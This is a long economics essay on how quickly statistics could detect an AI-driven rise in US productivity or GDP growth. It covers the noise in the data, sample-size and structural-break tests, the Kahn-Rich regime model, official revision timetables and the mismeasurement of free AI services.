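AI could also have its most important effects before GDP accelerates, as Kokotajlo argued in 2020. GDP reflects the whole range of things an economy produces, but power can depend on a few abilities. An AI system that greatly outperformed people at military planning or political persuasion could shift the balance of power while adding little to output.

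Charles Jones's argument about weak links supports this view. Strengthening one link in a chain adds little, but breaking one can do great damage. Jones and Tonetti calculate that unlimited free software would raise GDP by less than 2 percent. Jones warns that an AI system with superhuman programming skills could still help someone hack the financial system or a virology lab.

Paul Christiano, whose doubling test assumes that growth would give some warning, argued in 2018 that before anyone can build an AI system that doubles world output in a year, someone should be able to build a slightly worse one. That version would also be extremely valuable, so companies would compete to build and use it. Output might then grow by 50 percent a year before it grew by 100 percent.

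Christiano's argument about the order in which abilities will arrive is persuasive, but GDP also depends on the time between them. Companies need time to build data centers, reorganize work and get permission to use new systems. If AI research made a year's progress every five weeks, a powerful system might be obsolete before most companies had adopted it. Its developer might also use it mainly for AI research, which would barely affect GDP at first. For growth to be a useful warning, such systems would have to be in wide use for at least a year or two before stronger ones arrived.

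Slow growth would also be weak evidence about what comes later. In Jones and Tonetti's slower simulation, growth follows almost the same path for the next 75 years whether machines eventually do every task or people always remain essential. After that, growth explodes if machines do every task, but falls to about 0.5 percent a year if people remain essential.

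## How large and how long must a rise in growth be before it can be told from noise?

Growth in US output per hour varies so much from quarter to quarter that economists can take years to recognize a lasting change in its trend. They took about five years to accept that productivity growth had slowed after 1973, and about as long to accept that it had sped up after 1995. If AI raised growth by as much as computers did, the delay could be just as long. A jump to 10 percent a year would stand out within months, unless something temporary, such as a recovery from a slump, could also explain it.

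### How noisy the figures are

Quarterly growth in output per hour has averaged a little over 2 percent annualized since 1947, with a standard deviation of nearly 4 percentage points. Kahn and Rich found that the annualized rate was above 5 percent or below zero in 43 percent of quarters up to 2006. A single quarter of 4.9 percent annualized growth is therefore unremarkable.

The figures became steadier over time. Kahn and Rich reported in *Tracking the New Economy* (2003) that the standard deviation fell from 4.2 points in 1948–1973 to 3.0 points in 1974–1995 and 2.5 points in 1996–2001.

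Averaging over a year removes some of the noise, but one year of growth is still weak evidence about the trend. If quarterly errors are independent, the average of four quarters has half the standard deviation of one quarter, or between 1.3 and 2.1 points for those three periods. *Learning and Shifts in Long-Run Productivity Growth* (Edge, Laubach and Williams, 2004) found that the standard deviation of productivity growth was about as large as the trend shifts of the early 1970s and mid-1990s, which were roughly 1.5 points each.

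Erik Brynjolfsson estimated in February 2026 that US productivity had grown by about 2.7 percent in 2025, compared with an average of 1.4 percent a year over the past decade. If the trend were still 1.4 percent and the standard deviation of annual growth were 1.5 points, growth would reach 2.7 percent by chance in about one year out of five. Brynjolfsson told Fortune (2026) that confirming a new trend would take several more periods of sustained growth.

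### How many years of faster growth are enough?

The average of *n* years of growth has a standard error of σ/√*n*, where σ is the standard deviation of a single year. Suppose an economist decides to announce a higher trend only if this average is at least 1.645 standard errors above the old trend. If nothing has changed, there is a 5 percent chance of a false alarm. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a real rise, the rise must be another 0.84 standard errors above that cutoff. Calling the size of the rise δ and solving for *n* gives:

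*n* = ((1.645 + 0.84) × σ ÷ δ)²

This is a standard sample-size formula. Chalmers' *Calculation of sample sizes with normal distribution as a model* gives a version for detecting changes in either direction, which uses a slightly higher cutoff. The formula squares the size of the rise, so a rise half as large takes four times as long to confirm.

The table uses a σ of 1.5 points. The middle column assumes economists know the old trend exactly. The last column assumes they estimate it from 15 years of data, about the length of the slow period that began around 2005.

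| Rise in yearly growth | Years to confirm, old trend known | Years to confirm, old trend estimated |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 56 | Never |
| 1 point | 14 | Nearly 190 |
| 1.5 points | 6 | 10 to 11 |
| 2 points | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| 3 points | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| 8 points | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Most forecasts that treat AI as an ordinary technology are in the first two rows. If AI added half a percentage point a year to growth for a decade, as some of them predict, nobody could confirm it from the national productivity figures alone before the decade ended.

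The IT boom raised growth by about 1.5 percentage points for about nine years, which was just large and long enough for economists to confirm it before it ended. A one-point rise lasting nine years would have about a one-in-three chance of ending before they could confirm it, even if they knew the old trend exactly.

The wait also depends on which past rate economists compare with the new one. If output per hour grew by 4 percent a year, they could show in about four years that this was above the postwar average of 2.2 percent. Showing that it was a new record, above the 3 percent pace of the best US periods, would take 14 years because the gap is only one point.

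### What the formula assumes

The last column of the table shows how much the result depends on knowing the old trend. Estimating that trend from a 15-year average gives a standard error of about 0.39 points, which later data cannot reduce. A rise smaller than about 0.96 points would therefore not pass the test however long it lasted. Economists could instead estimate the old trend from all the data since 1947, but that average combines fast and slow periods, so it may not describe any trend that AI could break.

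The formula also assumes that errors in different years are independent. But productivity growth tends to fall in recessions and rise sharply at the start of recoveries, so several good years may share one temporary cause. If the correlation between one year's error and the next were 0.3, the time needed to tell a one-point rise from noise would grow from 14 years to about 26. Errors that tend to reverse the following year would shorten that time.

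Finally, the formula assumes that economists know when the change happened. In practice they often choose the date after seeing the data, and if they compare growth before and after every possible date, the largest difference will often look impressive by chance. Hansen (2012), in *Structural Breaks*, describes the usual remedy, which is to calculate a test statistic for every date and require a much higher value before treating the largest as significant. For a change in a single quantity, the statistic has to exceed 12.2 to be significant at the 1 percent level, compared with 6.6 if the date is known in advance. The higher threshold lengthens the wait by very roughly 60 percent.

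Economists could avoid this problem by choosing a date in advance, such as the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. But if AI began to affect productivity only in, say, 2027, the supposed boom period would include several years of ordinary growth, which would make the rise look smaller.

### How forecasters updated their estimates

Instead of waiting for a formal test, forecasters can revise their estimate of the trend a little each year. The simplest way to do this is a rule based on the Kalman filter, a method for estimating something that changes over time from noisy measurements:

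new estimate = old estimate + λ × (observed growth − old estimate)

The gain, λ, is the share of each year's surprise that forecasters treat as a change in the trend. If they think the trend is 1.5 percent and productivity then grows by 3 percent, a gain of 0.115 means they raise their estimate of the trend by 0.17 percentage points.

After a permanent shift in the trend, forecasters recognize a fraction λ of the remaining shift each year, apart from noise. The table shows what this implies for the three gains that Edge and colleagues considered.

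| Gain (λ) | Years to recognize half of a shift | Years to recognize 90 percent | Effect of one year 4 points above trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 8.3 | 28 | +0.3 points |
| 0.115 | 5.7 | 19 | +0.5 points |
| 0.22 | 2.8 | 9 | +0.9 points |

A higher gain means faster recognition but more mistaken reactions to unusual years. The best gain depends on how much the trend moves compared with the noise. A gain of 0.115, the main one in the paper, is best if the typical yearly change in the trend is about an eighth of the noise. With noise of 1.5 points, that is a change of about 0.2 points a year. Economists can't estimate this ratio well. In one study that Edge and colleagues cite, the 90 percent confidence interval for the gain included zero, so the estimate was consistent with a constant trend.

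Under the same assumptions, the estimated trend has a standard error of about half a percentage point even after decades of data, because the trend keeps moving. An estimate of 2 percent would be consistent with a true trend anywhere from about 1.2 to 2.8 percent. That range includes most of the difference between the periods of slow and fast growth in postwar US history.

This rule describes what forecasters did in the 1990s very well, though few would say they follow it. The table shows start-of-year estimates of long-run growth in output per hour from the Congressional Budget Office, the White House's Council of Economic Advisers and the Survey of Professional Forecasters. The last column shows the result of applying the rule to the data available at the time.

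| Percent a year | Congressional Budget Office | Council of Economic Advisers | Professional forecasters | Rule, λ = 0.115 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| 1996 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 1997 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| 1998 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 1999 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| 2000 | 2.3 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 1.9 |
| 2001 | 2.7 | 2.3 | 2.5 | 2.2 |
| 2002 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
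| 2003 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| 2004 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 2.6 | 2.6 |

Output per hour grew by about 3 percent a year over this period. Four years into the boom, the Council of Economic Advisers still put the trend at 1.3 percent. All three estimates then rose by 0.5 to 0.7 points in a single year. The professional forecasters' estimate peaked in 2004, just as the boom was ending.

Poor data explains only part of the delay. Early official figures badly understated growth in 1996, but when Edge and colleagues applied the rule to the figures as revised by 2004, it still gave only 1.8 percent for 1999. With a gain of 0.22, the estimate from the original data would have reached 2.1 percent in 2000, slightly above the 1.9 percent in the table, but it would have overshot to 3.2 percent by 2004.

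Individual economists revised their estimates at a similar pace. Alan Blinder put the trend at 1.1 percent in 1997, which matched average growth over the previous 23 years. Robert Gordon put it at 1.85 percent in 1999 and gradually raised his estimate to 2.5 percent by 2003.

The slowdown of the 1970s went unrecognized for about as long. The Council of Economic Advisers estimated the trend at 2.8 percent in 1970, 2.4 percent in 1974, 2.1 percent in 1977 and 1.5 percent in 1979. The last cut was the largest and came six years after the slowdown began. Academic economists did not begin to agree that growth had slowed until the late 1970s.

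A much larger shift would be obvious sooner, even to a forecaster who kept following the rule. If growth jumped from 2 to 30 percent, a forecaster using a gain of 0.115 would estimate the trend at above 5 percent after one year, higher than in any period of US history. The forecaster would also have good reason to drop the rule, since a gain that low makes sense only if the trend changes slowly.

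### How much does hindsight help?

Goto, Jacobs and van Norden (2025), in *Data-Driven Learning About Trend Productivity Growth*, measured how quickly uncertainty about the trend in a given year declines, starting from a forecast made before any data for that year existed. They measured uncertainty by the variance of the error. Once the year's figures and all their revisions were available, 67 percent of the initial uncertainty remained for labor productivity and 78 percent for total factor productivity (TFP). After twelve more years of data, 26 percent and 36 percent remained.

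Even these figures make the estimates look more precise than they are, because the margin of error depends on the square root of the variance. If 26 percent of the variance remains, the margin of error is still about half its original size. Twelve years after the event, an economist could therefore estimate the trend only about twice as precisely as someone forecasting it the year before.

Data on later growth improved the estimates somewhat more than revisions to the original figures did, so perfect statistics would not solve the problem. For example, the Congressional Budget Office's estimate of trend TFP growth for 2010 started at 1.2 percent, fell to 0.6 percent and then rose to 3.0 percent in 2021. The official figure for actual TFP growth in 2010 stayed near 3 percent throughout. The trend estimate moved because the agency changed its view of how far the economy had been from its potential,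 and so of how much of that year's growth was only a recovery.

### The Kahn-Rich model

If productivity figures are too noisy, other data might reveal the trend sooner. In standard growth theory, a lasting rise in productivity growth also raises the growth of pay and consumption by the same amount. Kahn and Rich therefore looked for a trend common to three series:

- output per hour
- real labor compensation per hour
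- real consumer spending divided by hours worked

They added a fourth series, hours worked with its own trend removed, to help separate the business cycle from the trend.

In one model, trend growth is always in one of two regimes, slow or fast, and occasionally switches between them. In the 2006 estimates, growth was 1.3 percent in the slow regime and 2.9 percent in the fast one. Each new set of figures changes the probability that the economy is in the fast regime.

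A simplified calculation shows why it helps to track pay and consumption as well as productivity. Suppose that yearly productivity growth has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, and that its trend is either slow (1.3 percent) or fast (3 percent). Growth of 3 percent in one year is only about 1.9 times as likely under the fast trend as under the slow one. If the fast trend starts with a probability of 10 percent, seven such years would raise that probability to 90 percent. If pay and consumption also grew by 3 percent, with independent errors of the same size, two to three years would be enough. The real benefit is smaller, because the same mistake in counting hours or measuring prices can affect all three series.

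Using the extra series and data up to 2002, Kahn and Rich found a probability of about 97 percent that the economy was in the fast-growth regime. With only productivity and hours, the probability was about 50 percent, even though the boom had already lasted more than six years.

But the full model gave more false alarms than the version with only productivity and hours. For each date, the table compares the probability of the fast regime based on data up to then with the probability in hindsight.

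| Date | Probability of fast growth, data to that date | Probability in hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 72% | 10% |
| 1986 | 82% | 8% |
| 1992 | 67% | 5% |
| Late 1998 | 69% | More than 95% |

The middle column does not distinguish the real change in 1998 from the three false alarms. The probability rose above 90 percent only after one more quarter of data. These figures also overstate how well the model would have worked at the time, because Kahn and Rich used revised data and estimated the model's settings from the whole period.

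In their later article, they repeated the test for the 1990s using the figures available each August at the time. The probability of fast growth rose noticeably in 1998 and by 1999 was close to the value calculated in hindsight. They concluded that the model would have detected the change within two years.

The delay in that claim runs from 1997, the model's start date for the boom. Most economists date the start to 1995 or 1996, which would make the delay three or four years. The official forecasters raised their estimates sharply in early 2000, so the model was six months to a year and a half ahead of them.

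### The model's record after 2005

From mid-2005, slow growth in pay raised the probability of the slow regime. The Bureau of Labor Statistics then revised pay growth upward, and by November 2006 the probability had fallen below 5 percent. Kahn and Rich called this a false alarm.

Less than a year later, new data reversed that conclusion. Between June and August 2007, the model began to show a high probability that slow growth had returned in 2004, as Kahn and Rich explained in *The Productivity Slowdown Reaffirmed* (2011). The warning of 2005–06 had been right and it was a mistake to dismiss it, even though the pay figures behind it were wrong.

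The model's estimates then shifted back and forth for several years. Productivity seemed to grow by more than 6 percent in 2009, as the economy recovered from recession, which raised the probability of fast growth again. In mid-2011 the probability of slow growth was only about 40 percent. That August, two weak quarters and downward revisions to the previous three years raised it to 90 percent.

Estimates for a single past quarter changed just as much. Van Norden (2010), in *Current Trends in the Analysis of Canadian Productivity Growth*, tracked the model's probability that growth had been slow in early 2006. The probability was well under 10 percent in September 2006 and well over 95 percent by December 2008, then fell below 60 percent over the next 15 months.

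The pandemic caused another brief signal of faster growth, which had faded by 2022. In August 2024 the model still indicated slow growth, despite strong productivity figures in 2023. By November it put the probability of fast growth at 41 percent, according to the Cleveland Fed's *Is High Productivity Growth Returning?* (2025). The change came mainly from a data revision that added only 0.2 percentage points a year to average productivity growth since 2019, and slightly more to pay and consumption growth.

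In a similar model at the San Francisco Fed, the probability that growth was fast at the end of 2025 was 57 percent using labor productivity and 21 percent using TFP. When the bank's economists ran the model on data only up to 1997, the probabilities were rising but far from 100 percent, although the IT boom was already under way.

A high probability of the fast regime in either model would not show that AI had broken the long-run trend. Van Norden objects that any speed-up in the Kahn-Rich model must be a return to the growth of the 1960s. The model has only two regimes, and the fast one is about 3 percent a year, so it can detect another IT boom. But if productivity grew by 6 percent a year, the model would only give a probability near 1 for the fast regime.

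### Tests for recent breaks

Structural-break tests check whether the growth rate changed at some point during a period. Hansen (2001), in *The New Econometrics of Structural Change*, applied them to labor productivity in US durable-goods manufacturing. He found strong evidence of a change in the mid-1990s, but no break in the early 1970s.

For the whole economy, the results depend on the measure of productivity. Edge and colleagues tested for a single break in US labor productivity growth between 1948 and 2003. The *p*-value was about 10 percent for the nonfarm business sector, above the usual 5 percent threshold, and about 1 percent for a slightly broader measure that included farms. The test may be weak here because it allows only one break, while growth had slowed and then recovered.

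The usual tests are least useful for recent changes. They need plenty of data on both sides of a break, so Hansen recommends not looking for breaks in the first and last 15 percent of the period. With data from 1947 to 2026, that excludes any break after about 2014, including any caused by generative AI. Using a shorter period doesn't help, because the tests then have too little data after the break and give too many false alarms.

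Small samples can also make a result look stronger than it is. Hansen tested for a break in a model of US GDP growth from 1960 to 2011 and got a *p*-value of 0.8 percent. When he used simulations suited to a sample of that size, the *p*-value rose to about 11 percent.

The economist Donald Andrews developed a test for a break at the end of a data sample. It compares the latest forecast errors with those in every earlier stretch of the same length. If the recent errors are larger than nearly all the earlier ones, a break has probably occurred. In *Testing for Recent Trends in US Productivity Growth* (2006), van Norden proposed a test for recent breaks that can work with a single new observation, but he found that ignoring data revisions seriously distorts such tests.

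In his 2010 paper, van Norden used simulated data based on Canadian productivity to see how quickly the Andrews test detects a change. Trend growth in the simulations started at 1.4 percent a year.

| New trend growth | Rise | Time for about an even chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1% | 0.7 points | 5 years |
| 2.8% | 1.4 points | 1.5 years |
| 4.2% | 2.8 points | Less than a year |

Van Norden's detection times are shorter than those from the sample-size formula, partly because he required only an even chance of detection instead of 80 percent. Canadian growth was also less volatile in the period he used as a model, with a quarterly standard deviation of 1.7 points. At US levels of noise, the same changes would take two to three times as long to detect. He also assumed that the economist tests for a change at the correct date.

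On real Canadian data, the test gave significant results around 1991, 2001 and 2008, mostly during recessions. These results tended to vanish as new figures arrived. More volatile growth can also produce a significant result even if the trend hasn't changed, which makes the test hard to interpret after a crisis.

Even strong evidence of a break may not show when it happened. In Hansen's GDP example, the best estimate of the break date was late 1980. One method gave a 90 percent confidence interval of about three years, while another gave an interval of 30 years. With an interval that wide, economists could not tell whether faster growth began before or after companies adopted AI.

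### False alarms or delay

With any method, allowing fewer false alarms means waiting longer to detect a real rise. The table shows the sample-size formula's results for different false-alarm rates, again assuming a standard deviation of 1.5 points and an 80 percent chance of detecting a real rise.

| Chance of a false alarm | Years to confirm a 1-point rise | Years to confirm a 1.5-point rise | Years to confirm a 3-point rise |
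|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6.4 | 2.8 | 0.7 |
| 10% | 10 | 4.5 | 1.1 |
| 5% | 14 | 6.2 | 1.5 |
| 1% | 23 | 10 | 2.5 |

These rates apply to a single test, but economists test again whenever new figures come out. Ten independent tests, each with a 5 percent false-alarm rate, would have about a 40 percent chance of producing at least one false alarm. Repeated tests of the same series share most of their data, so the real chance is lower, but still well above 5 percent.

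The right balance between false alarms and missed changes depends on how much harm each would do. Many economists think the Federal Reserve kept interest rates too low in the 1970s because it didn't know that productivity growth had slowed, and that this contributed to double-digit inflation. In the 1990s, its policymakers held off raising rates despite strong growth because they recognized that new technology was raising productivity. A central bank therefore has good reason to act when it sees a 60 or 70 percent probability that the trend has changed, and to reverse course if later data show it was wrong.

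Claiming that AI has ended a century-old pattern requires a lower false-alarm rate, since waiting a few more years to say so does little harm. Lowering the rate from 5 percent to 1 percent adds only one year to the wait if growth rises by 3 percentage points. If growth rises by only 1 point, it adds nearly nine years, and the boom might be over by then.

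## How soon do official statistics report growth, and how much do they change later?

The first official figure for US GDP growth appears about a month after a quarter ends, and the first for labor productivity about a week later. Both are later revised. *Revisions to Gross Domestic Product, Gross Domestic Income, and Their Major Components* (Fixler, de Francisco and Schaaf, 2024) found that from 1999 to 2022, the growth rate first published for a quarter differed from the rate in the latest data by an average of 1.2 percentage points. A revision that large would hardly matter if growth had jumped to 10 percent a year, but it is nearly as large as the whole acceleration of the late 1990s.

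### The American timetable

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) bases its productivity figures on output data from the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), so they always come out after GDP.

| Release | Usual timing |
|---|---|
| GDP, first estimate | 1 month after the quarter |
| Labor productivity, preliminary | 5 to 6 weeks after the quarter |
| GDP, second estimate | 2 months after the quarter |
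| Labor productivity, revised | 9 to 10 weeks after the quarter |
| GDP, third estimate | 3 months after the quarter |
| Total factor productivity (TFP) | March of the following year |
| TFP for major industries | November of the following year |
| Annual update of GDP | September |
| Payroll benchmark | February |
| Comprehensive update of GDP | About every five years |

Where data are missing for the first GDP estimate, BEA extends recent trends, so the estimate would probably understate a sudden change in growth. A large survey of service companies arrives only in time for the second estimate. Many of AI's effects would probably be in services, so some would first appear as revisions.

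Each September, the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) revises several years of GDP estimates. In 2024 it revised every quarter from early 2019 to early 2024 (BEA, 2024). It uses these annual updates mainly to bring in fuller data and better methods. It leaves most changes of definition to its comprehensive updates, such as the one in 2013, when it began to count research and development as investment. Comprehensive updates come about every five years. The latest was in 2023, so the next is due around 2028.

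TFP takes longest because BLS also has to estimate capital. BLS published its first TFP figure for 2024 on March 21, 2025. That December, its *Revised total factor productivity 2024* (2025) raised TFP growth in private business by 0.2 percentage points, to 1.5 percent. The 2025 figures in BLS's *Total Factor Productivity for Major Industries* came out on November 20, 2026, so official evidence on which industries AI has made more efficient arrives almost 11 months after the year ends.

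Estimates of hours worked are also revised. BLS estimates employment from a monthly survey of employers, then corrects it once a year against tax records that cover nearly every job. It planned to publish a preliminary estimate of the latest correction, called the payroll benchmark, on August 28, 2026, and the final one in February 2027, according to Newsquawk. If the tax records show that employment grew by half a percentage point less over a year than the survey suggested, and the estimates of average hours and output stay the same, the estimate of productivity growth for that year rises by half a point.

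Official figures can also arrive late. The Productivity Institute notes that the 43-day government shutdown in late 2025 delayed third-quarter productivity figures by two months, to January 8, 2026. BEA also replaced its usual third estimate of GDP for that quarter with an "updated" estimate, published on January 22, over a month after the planned date, according to its *Gross Domestic Product, 3rd Quarter 2025 (Updated Estimate)* (2026).

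### The size of a typical revision

The table gives the average size of revisions to real GDP growth, ignoring whether they were up or down.

| Revision | Average size, percentage points |
|---|---|
| First estimate to second | 0.45 |
| First estimate to third | 0.58 |
| First estimate to latest data | 1.21 |
| Third estimate to latest data | 1.19 |
| Calendar-year growth, earliest estimate to latest data | 0.37 |

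Waiting two more months for the third estimate barely helps, because that estimate still differs from the latest figure by about 1.2 points on average. Most of the change comes in the annual and comprehensive updates. Upward and downward revisions to the first estimate cancelled out almost exactly over the period, so there is no reason to expect the next revision to go either way. The final rate should be within about 2.6 points of the first estimate roughly nine times out of ten, so a first estimate of 3 percent is compatible with a final rate anywhere from near zero to more than 5 percent.

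These averages include the 2008 financial crisis and the pandemic, when estimation was unusually hard. Fixler and colleagues consider the early estimates reliable overall, with few exceptions, including those two periods and the recovery from the high-tech bust. All three were turning points, as a break caused by AI would be, so early estimates may be less reliable then too.

Annual figures are much more dependable than quarterly ones, since errors in one quarter often offset errors in the next. Figures for parts of GDP are less dependable. The average revision from first estimate to latest data is 1.1 percentage points for consumer spending, 3.3 for business investment and 8.3 for business structures, a category that includes data centers.

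Timetables elsewhere are similar. Eurostat publishes its first GDP estimate for the euro area about 30 days after the quarter ends, while Britain's Office for National Statistics takes about six weeks. British revisions can be large even for whole years. In September 2023 the office raised its estimate of growth in 2021 from 7.6 to 8.7 percent.

### The third quarter of 2026

US productivity growth in the third quarter of 2026 changed by more than a percentage point within five weeks.

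| Date | Release | Annualized growth |
|---|---|---|
| October 29 | GDP, first estimate | 3.4% |
| November 5 | Labor productivity, preliminary | 3.6% |
| November 25 | GDP, second estimate | 4.3% |
| December 8 | Labor productivity, revised | 4.9% |

Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) covered the preliminary productivity figure on the day of its release. That figure came from output growth of 3.7 percent and hours growth of 0.1 percent. The Bureau of Labor Statistics later raised output growth by 1.2 points and lowered hours growth by 0.1, so nearly all of the revision came from BEA's new estimate of GDP. Productivity growth was revised more than GDP growth because nonfarm business produces only about three-quarters of GDP. If the rest of GDP stays the same, a 0.9-point revision to GDP growth requires a 1.2-point revision to business output growth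 (0.9 ÷ 0.75).

The GDP revision was twice the average for that stage but not extraordinary, since about nine in ten such revisions fall between −0.9 and +1.1 percentage points. Brown (2026) attributes the revision to stronger consumer spending and to business investment in software and the AI buildout (*U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*).

The estimate of full-year growth changed much less, from 2.1 percent in BLS's *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* to 2.4 percent in the December release.

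An earlier revision that year went the other way. On March 5, 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics estimated that productivity grew 2.8 percent in the last quarter of 2025. By March 24 it had lowered the figure to 1.8 percent because its estimate of output growth had fallen from 2.6 to 1.5 percent, according to Ferreira (2026), in *US Labor Productivity Growth Slows to 1.8% in Q4 2025*. The first estimate was therefore a point too high, whereas the preliminary figure available in November was more than a point too low.

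### Output measured from spending and from income

Every dollar that someone spends on a final product becomes income for someone else, as pay, profit, interest, rent or tax. BEA can therefore measure output by adding up the spending, which gives GDP, or the incomes, which gives gross domestic income (GDI). The two totals should be equal, but BEA estimates them from largely separate surveys and tax records. These sources have different gaps and sampling errors, and may record the same sale at different times. BEA calls the difference between the two totals the statistical discrepancy.

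Estimates of GDP and GDI growth can differ widely for the same quarter. In its first estimate for the third quarter of 2025, the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA 2025) put real GDI growth at 2.4 percent and the average of GDI and GDP growth at 3.4 percent, which implies that GDP grew about two points faster than GDI. For the third quarter of 2026, its estimates were nearly equal, at 4.4 percent for GDI and 4.3 percent for GDP.

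That agreement supports the GDP figure less than it seems to, because early GDI estimates are unreliable. BEA has no GDI figure in the first month after a quarter ends because companies have not yet reported their profits. About five months after the quarter ends, it replaces its early estimates of pay with data from the same tax records that correct the payroll survey. This revision changes GDI growth by an average of 1.6 percentage points, and for the third quarter of 2026 it is due around the end of February 2027. Annual updates can change GDI growth further. The September 2024 update raised it for the second quarter of that year from 1.3 to 3.4 percent and left GDP growth at 3.0 percent, according to Capital Brief's *Revised US GDP shows robust pandemic bounce back*.

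Fixler and colleagues recommend the average of GDP and GDI as more reliable than either measure alone. Their own figures support this only partly, because the average was revised less than GDI but more than GDP. From the third estimate to the latest data, growth in current dollars changed by a mean of 1.26 percentage points for GDP, 1.91 for GDI and 1.41 for the average of the two. A measure that is revised little can still be wrong, since nobody observes the true figure, so a large gap between GDP and GDI remains a useful warning.

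The distinction also helps interpret the most striking number in the December productivity release. Output per hour in nonfinancial corporations (companies other than banks, insurers and the like) grew at an annualized rate of 8.9 percent in the third quarter of 2026 and by 5.0 percent over the year. BEA estimates these companies' output from their incomes, and their profits per unit of output had risen by 18.7 percent in a year. Early profit figures are among the least reliable in the national accounts, and the annualized growth rate of profits changes by an average of 16.6 percentage points between the third estimate and the latest data.

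The 8.9 percent was also a first estimate, even though it appeared in a release of revised figures, because BLS has to wait for the profit data. It is hard to reconcile with the rest of the accounts. Nonfinancial corporations produce roughly half of GDP, and BLS estimated that their output grew 9.7 percent. That would add nearly 5 points to the growth of total income, which was 4.4 percent. Unless differences between price indexes explain the gap, the other half of the economy must have shrunk during a strong quarter. Later revisions will probably lower the 8.9 percent figure.

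### If growth broke from its trend in January 2027

The table shows two hypothetical cases in which labor productivity has been growing by 2 percent a year and its trend rises on January 1, 2027, to 3.5 percent in the first case and 10 percent in the second. In both, hours worked stay flat, the agencies publish in the same months as in recent years, and quarterly growth varies around its trend with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. The average revisions are those for GDP, scaled up for nonfarm business.

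| Date | New figure | Trend rises to 3.5% | Trend jumps to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late April 2027 | First GDP figure | About 2.6% | About 7.5% |
| Early May 2027 | First productivity figure | Usually 0.5 to 6.5% | Usually 7 to 13% |
| Early June 2027 | First revised productivity figure | Average revision is 40% of the rise | Average revision is under 10% of the rise |
| Early August 2027 | Productivity, second quarter | Still inconclusive | Clear |
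| Late September 2027 | First annual update to include early 2027 | Average revision is two-thirds of the rise | Average revision is an eighth of the rise |
| Early February 2028 | Productivity growth over all of 2027 | Usually 2 to 5% | Usually 8.5 to 11.5% |
| March 2028 | First official TFP figure for 2027 | Up to 0.9 points higher | Up to 5 points higher |
| September 2028 | First update covering all of 2027 | Still inconclusive | Settles the exact rate |
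| February 2033 | Productivity, end of 2032 | Clear, if the old trend is known | |

In the first case, nobody would notice anything in 2027. GDP growth of 2.6 percent is ordinary, and productivity would grow 3.5 percent or more in almost a third of quarters even if its trend were still 2 percent. Economists would have to wait until 2033 because they need six years of data to tell a rise of 1.5 points from noise. If they must also estimate the old trend, they would have to wait until 2037 or 2038. Publication adds only about five weeks. Revisions also add little, because the early years would have been revised several times by 2033, and an error of half a point in the final year would change a six-year average by less than a tenth of a point.

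If growth jumped to 10 percent, almost all of the wait would be for the figures to be published. If the trend were still 2 percent and the noise followed a normal distribution, a quarter that strong would occur by chance less than once in 200 quarters. Extreme quarters are more common than that in real data, especially after slumps, so it would be worth waiting for the August figures to see whether a second quarter was also strong. By then, the main correction still to come for the hours data would be the payroll benchmark, which has a preliminary estimate due later that month and a final one due in February 2028. That correction would have to be many times its usual size to account for a jump of 8 points.

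The first TFP figure would understate a break of either size. Annual growth compares yearly averages, so if growth accelerated in January, the first year's figure would capture only about five-eighths of the acceleration. Measured TFP growth would rise by at most 0.9 percentage points in the first case and 5 in the second, and by less if some of the gain came from new equipment. The full effect would not appear until March 2029, in the figures for 2028. The San Francisco Fed's quarterly TFP series would provide an unofficial estimate sooner, but it relies on the same early estimates of output and hours.

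## Do the national accounts miss what digital and AI services are worth?

The national accounts value most services at what people pay for them, so they leave out most of what a free chatbot is worth to its users. Revisions never add this value, because it falls outside the definition of GDP. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* estimates that by July 2026, generative AI was giving Americans benefits worth about $183 billion a year more than they paid for it. For the accounts to miss one percentage point of US growth, that figure would have to rise by about $300 billion in one year, and by more in each year after that.

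### Free services, better services and work done at home

*Making AI Count* (Coyle and Poquiz, 2025) reports that ChatGPT had about 400 million weekly users in May 2025 but only 15.5 million subscribers to its standard paid plan. The subscriptions count toward GDP as household spending. Nearly everyone else paid nothing, so GDP includes nothing for their use. When advertising funds a free service, such as a search engine or social network, statisticians treat the service as something advertisers buy to help sell their own products.

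Paid services can also be worth more than the accounts show. Suppose an AI tutor costs $20 a month for two years, but the second year's version is 25 percent better, meaning customers value four months of it as much as five months of the old one. The price of a given amount of tutoring has therefore fallen by 20 percent. If the deflator overlooks the improvement, the accounts record none of the growth that came from it.

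| | Year 1 | Year 2, improvement counted | Year 2, improvement overlooked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subscribers | 1 million | 1 million | 1 million |
| Spending | $240 million | $240 million | $240 million |
| Price index | 100 | 80 | 100 |
| Real output in year 1 prices | $240 million | $300 million | $240 million |
| Real growth | | 25% | 0% |

Statistical agencies try to adjust prices for changes in quality. *Missing Growth from Creative Destruction* (Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues, 2018) cites an estimate that such adjustments lowered US consumer price inflation by 1.8 percentage points in 1995. The adjustments work best when a company improves its own product. When a rival's product replaces the old one, statisticians usually assume that its price moved in line with the prices of products that survived.

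In an example from the same paper, 80 percent of products don't improve, and their prices rise by 4 percent. The other 20 percent improve enough for their quality-adjusted prices to fall by 6 percent. Half of those improvements come from existing producers and half from new rivals. True inflation is 2 percent, so if spending grows by 4 percent, real output grows by 2 percent. Leaving out the rivals' products raises measured inflation to 2.9 percent and lowers measured real growth to 1.1 percent.

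When statisticians overlook an improvement in a product, they understate GDP only if the product goes to a final buyer. Suppose a law firm rents an AI system to draft contracts, and statisticians miss an improvement in the system. They understate both the AI company's output and the law firm's inputs, and the two errors cancel in GDP. The improvement can still raise measured GDP by helping the firm serve more clients, but better advice to the same clients may go unrecorded.

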